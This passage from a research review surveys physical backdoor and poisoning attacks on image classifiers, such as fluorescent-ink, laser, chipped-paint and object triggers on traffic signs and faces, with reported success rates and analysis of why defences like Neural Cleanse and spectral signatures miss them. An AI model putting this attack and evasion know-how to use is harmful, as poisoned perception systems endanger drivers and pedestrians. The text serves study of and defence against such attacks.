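For the other attack, the researchers imitated chipped paint along the edges of ten real signs and took 1,000 photographs. Pictures of the same sign resemble each other, so the photographs are closer to ten independent tests than to a thousand. Unlike a laser spot, chipped paint has an innocent explanation. But it is easier to simulate than fog or a reflection, because it covers part of the sign instead of mixing with the whole image.

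### Fluorescent ink

Wu and colleagues used an ink that is transparent in ordinary light and glows green under an ultraviolet lamp. To poison 5% of each training set, they drew faint green four-sided shapes on the pictures, using colours taken from photographs of the real glow, and relabelled them. On composite images, the attack's success rates averaged about 97% across German, Belgian and Chinese signs.

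They then placed a treated sign on a closed test road and photographed it from several distances and angles:

| Distance | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 90% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
| 2 metres | 90% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
| 3 metres | Pattern not clearly visible | 90% to 100% |
| 4 metres | Pattern not clearly visible | 50% to 100% |

The ranges cover different viewing angles. Every value is a multiple of ten, so each probably comes from about ten trials, and the difference between 90% and 100% may be a single picture. Wu and colleagues report no success rate for cases where the pattern was not clearly visible, which an attacker would count as failures.

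The distances are also very short. A car at 50 km/h covers 2 metres in about a seventh of a second, and it has to read a sign long before it gets that close. The experiment shows that a network trained on composites can recognise the real glow, but not that the attack would work on a moving car in daylight.

Daylight would cause similar trouble for other triggers made of added light, including real reflections, and Refool's formula does not reproduce this.

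Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, tried to prepare the network for such changes. They photographed a fluorescent pattern at different distances and under different amounts of light, used software to generate the stages in between, and pasted the results onto pictures of signs. They report that the attack worked in physical tests against sign detectors and vision-language models. However, they assume an attacker who controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model, and who therefore has more power than someone who can only slip pictures into a dataset.

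### Photographed objects

Wenger and colleagues ran a grade 4 test, with real triggers in both training and testing. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, some with nothing added and the rest with one of seven objects: coloured dots, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and earrings. In each training set, a quarter of the photographs showed the trigger and were relabelled as the target person.

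With the first of three networks, every object except the earrings triggered the backdoor at least 98% of the time. With the other two, the lowest rate among those six objects was 81%, for white tape. A network trained on clean data scored 10%, presumably because one volunteer in ten was the target and the researchers counted that person's own pictures as successes.

The earrings succeeded only 58% to 85% of the time, and with one network they reduced clean accuracy to 63%. The cause was their position, since success also fell when the researchers used software to move other triggers off the face, from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. The networks relied mostly on the middle of the face and learned little from the edges. A reflection mainly on the background might fail for the same reason, even if it was easy to see.

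The same study includes a grade 3 test. Wenger and colleagues trained networks on faces with sunglasses or bandanas added by software, then tested them on people wearing the real things. The success rates closely followed those on composites. This result is encouraging for an attacker, but sunglasses hide what is behind them, so the software only has to put a picture of them in the right place, without calculating how light from two sources combines.

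These tests were also easier in one respect than the early experiments with glasses by Chen and colleagues. The same ten volunteers appeared in training and testing, photographed with the same model of phone, whereas Chen and colleagues always tested on a person who was not in the poisoned pictures.

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* comes closer to the variety of ordinary photographs because nobody staged the pictures. Wenger and colleagues searched public collections for objects that often appear alongside many others, such as jeans, and relabelled the pictures that contained them. On sets drawn from ImageNet, the average attack success rate was 58%, and clean accuracy was 70%, compared with 81% without a backdoor. With jeans as the trigger, the attack success rate was 59% to 71%, depending on the network.

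These rates are well below those for the staged photographs. The two studies differ in several ways, so variety in the trigger may not be the only cause. But learning to recognize jeans from thousands of strangers' pictures is harder for a network than learning to recognize a particular pair of sunglasses, and real fog and reflections vary at least as much as jeans do.

### When the trigger changes between training and testing

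All of these results depend on how closely the trigger at test time matches the one in training. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) studied attacks whose trigger had the same appearance and position in every picture, as most had until then. These attacks became much less effective when the test trigger looked different or appeared somewhere else, as it usually does in front of a camera. Randomly transforming the poisoned pictures during training reduced the problem.

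The laser photographs show the same effect. When Xu and colleagues drew every training spot in the centre of the sign, one of their networks responded to 40.7% of the photographs with red spots and 48.1% of those with green. The rates rose to 81.5% and 83.8% when they drew the spots in random positions. Colour mattered even more, as a network trained on red spots responded to only 5% of photographs with green spots of the same shape.

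Refool has an advantage here because it adds a randomly chosen reflection to each poisoned picture, so the network trains on reflections of many shapes and strengths. But this variety doesn't correct the errors that the formula introduces into every composite.

Training on a wide range of triggers also makes it more likely that the backdoor will be activated by accident. Jiang and colleagues tested their networks on composites with randomly chosen tints, which were not supposed to activate the backdoor. These pictures activated it 76% of the time on one set of signs and 82% on the other. Random patterns of chipped paint activated it 81% and 88% of the time. Adding pictures with random tints or chips and correct labels to the training set reduced the accidental rate to below 0.1%.

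This remedy would not suit a natural effect such as fog, which changes from hour to hour. Correctly labelled pictures of other fog would prevent it from triggering the backdoor by accident, but the backdoor would then respond only to one particular fog, which the attacker can't reproduce when needed. A filter or a laser avoids this problem because the attacker can bring the same one each time.

### Defences against photographed triggers

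Some of these groups also tried standard defences. In tests by Wenger and colleagues, Neural Cleanse detected 60% of the models with a coloured-dot backdoor, 30% of those with white tape, 10% of those with sunglasses, and none of those with tattoos or bandanas. Spectral signatures, which looks for statistical outliers among the training pictures, found just over 40% of the poisoned ones. When the researchers removed those and retrained the network, the attack's success rate fell by less than 2%.

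They suggest that these methods fail because a real object activates many of the same neurons as a clean picture. Across their models, the correlation between the two activity patterns ranged from 0.33 to 0.86. Liu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why Refool survived fine-tuning, and the results with photographed objects partly support it. The high poisoning rate may also have contributed, since poisoned pictures that make up a quarter of a training set are too numerous to stand out as outliers.

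Xu and colleagues tested software closer to a restoration filter. It searches for regions with the known colour and shape of a laser spot, masks them and fills the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The attack still succeeded more than 48% of the time, because angle and lighting had changed many spots too much for the software to find. The software also wrongly identified parts of ordinary signs as spots, which lowered clean accuracy by 14%.

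A laser spot should be one of the easier triggers to remove, since it covers a small area and has a known colour. Yet this filter left about half of the attack intact, which suggests that removing real reflections would not be simple. But the filter was basic, while the program that removes reflections in Liu and colleagues' tests had learned from many examples.

### Shadows and other light at test time

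The best evidence for shadows in real scenes is still the test-time attack by Zhong and colleagues, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with both computed and real shadows. Among later test-time attacks, *Lurking in the Shadows* (2024) used shadows against lane-detection systems, and *Invisible Reflections* (2024) used infrared laser reflections against sign recognition.

The shadow positions that worked on the computer also worked on the road, even though the simulation crudely represented a shadow as a flat, darkened triangle. A simulation therefore does not have to be accurate in every detail to predict how a network will react.

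The results do not demonstrate a backdoor, because the networks learned from clean data. A backdoored network would have to learn to treat the shadow as a trigger, even though its training set also contains correctly labelled signs in the shade.

The high success rate would complicate a backdoor test, because the same shadows would also cause errors in a network without a backdoor. Researchers would need to photograph signs with shadows in ordinary positions, run the photos through a backdoored network and a clean one, and compare how often each predicted the target class. Xu and colleagues made this comparison for laser spots, and their result is convincing largely because the clean network's rate was zero.

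The same reasoning applies to the experiment with water sprayed on glass, where the researchers kept only the frames that misled a normal network. A similar but unfiltered set of photographs could be used to test a raindrop backdoor.

### From computed fog to real fog

Research on driving in bad weather has tested whether networks trained on computed fog cope with real fog. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2018), by Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, introduced *Foggy Cityscapes*, a set of street scenes with computed fog. They used it to train networks that label each pixel of a scene, then tested the networks on 101 photographs of real fog. The training improved the results significantly, so computed fog is evidently similar enough to real fog to be useful.

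The driving networks had correct labels for every foggy picture, so they learned to recognise cars and roads despite the fog. Any training on low-contrast pictures helps with that, even if the fog has the wrong tint or thickens at the wrong rate. The same errors could make a backdoor fail, because a backdoored network has to detect the fog itself and use it as the trigger.

So the driving results make it plausible that a fog backdoor could carry over, but they don't show how often. A researcher could find out fairly easily with the method of *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, because some driving datasets record the weather in each picture. Training a network on computed fog and testing it on the real foggy pictures would be a grade 3 test. Relabelling some of the real foggy pictures and training on those instead would make it grade 4.

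The main difficulty would be separating fog from the conditions that accompany it. Foggy pictures may come from a few cities or a few mornings, with headlights on and wet roads, and a network could learn any of these as the trigger instead. The researcher would need correctly labelled, fog-free pictures of the same streets at the same time of day, so that only the fog could serve as the trigger.
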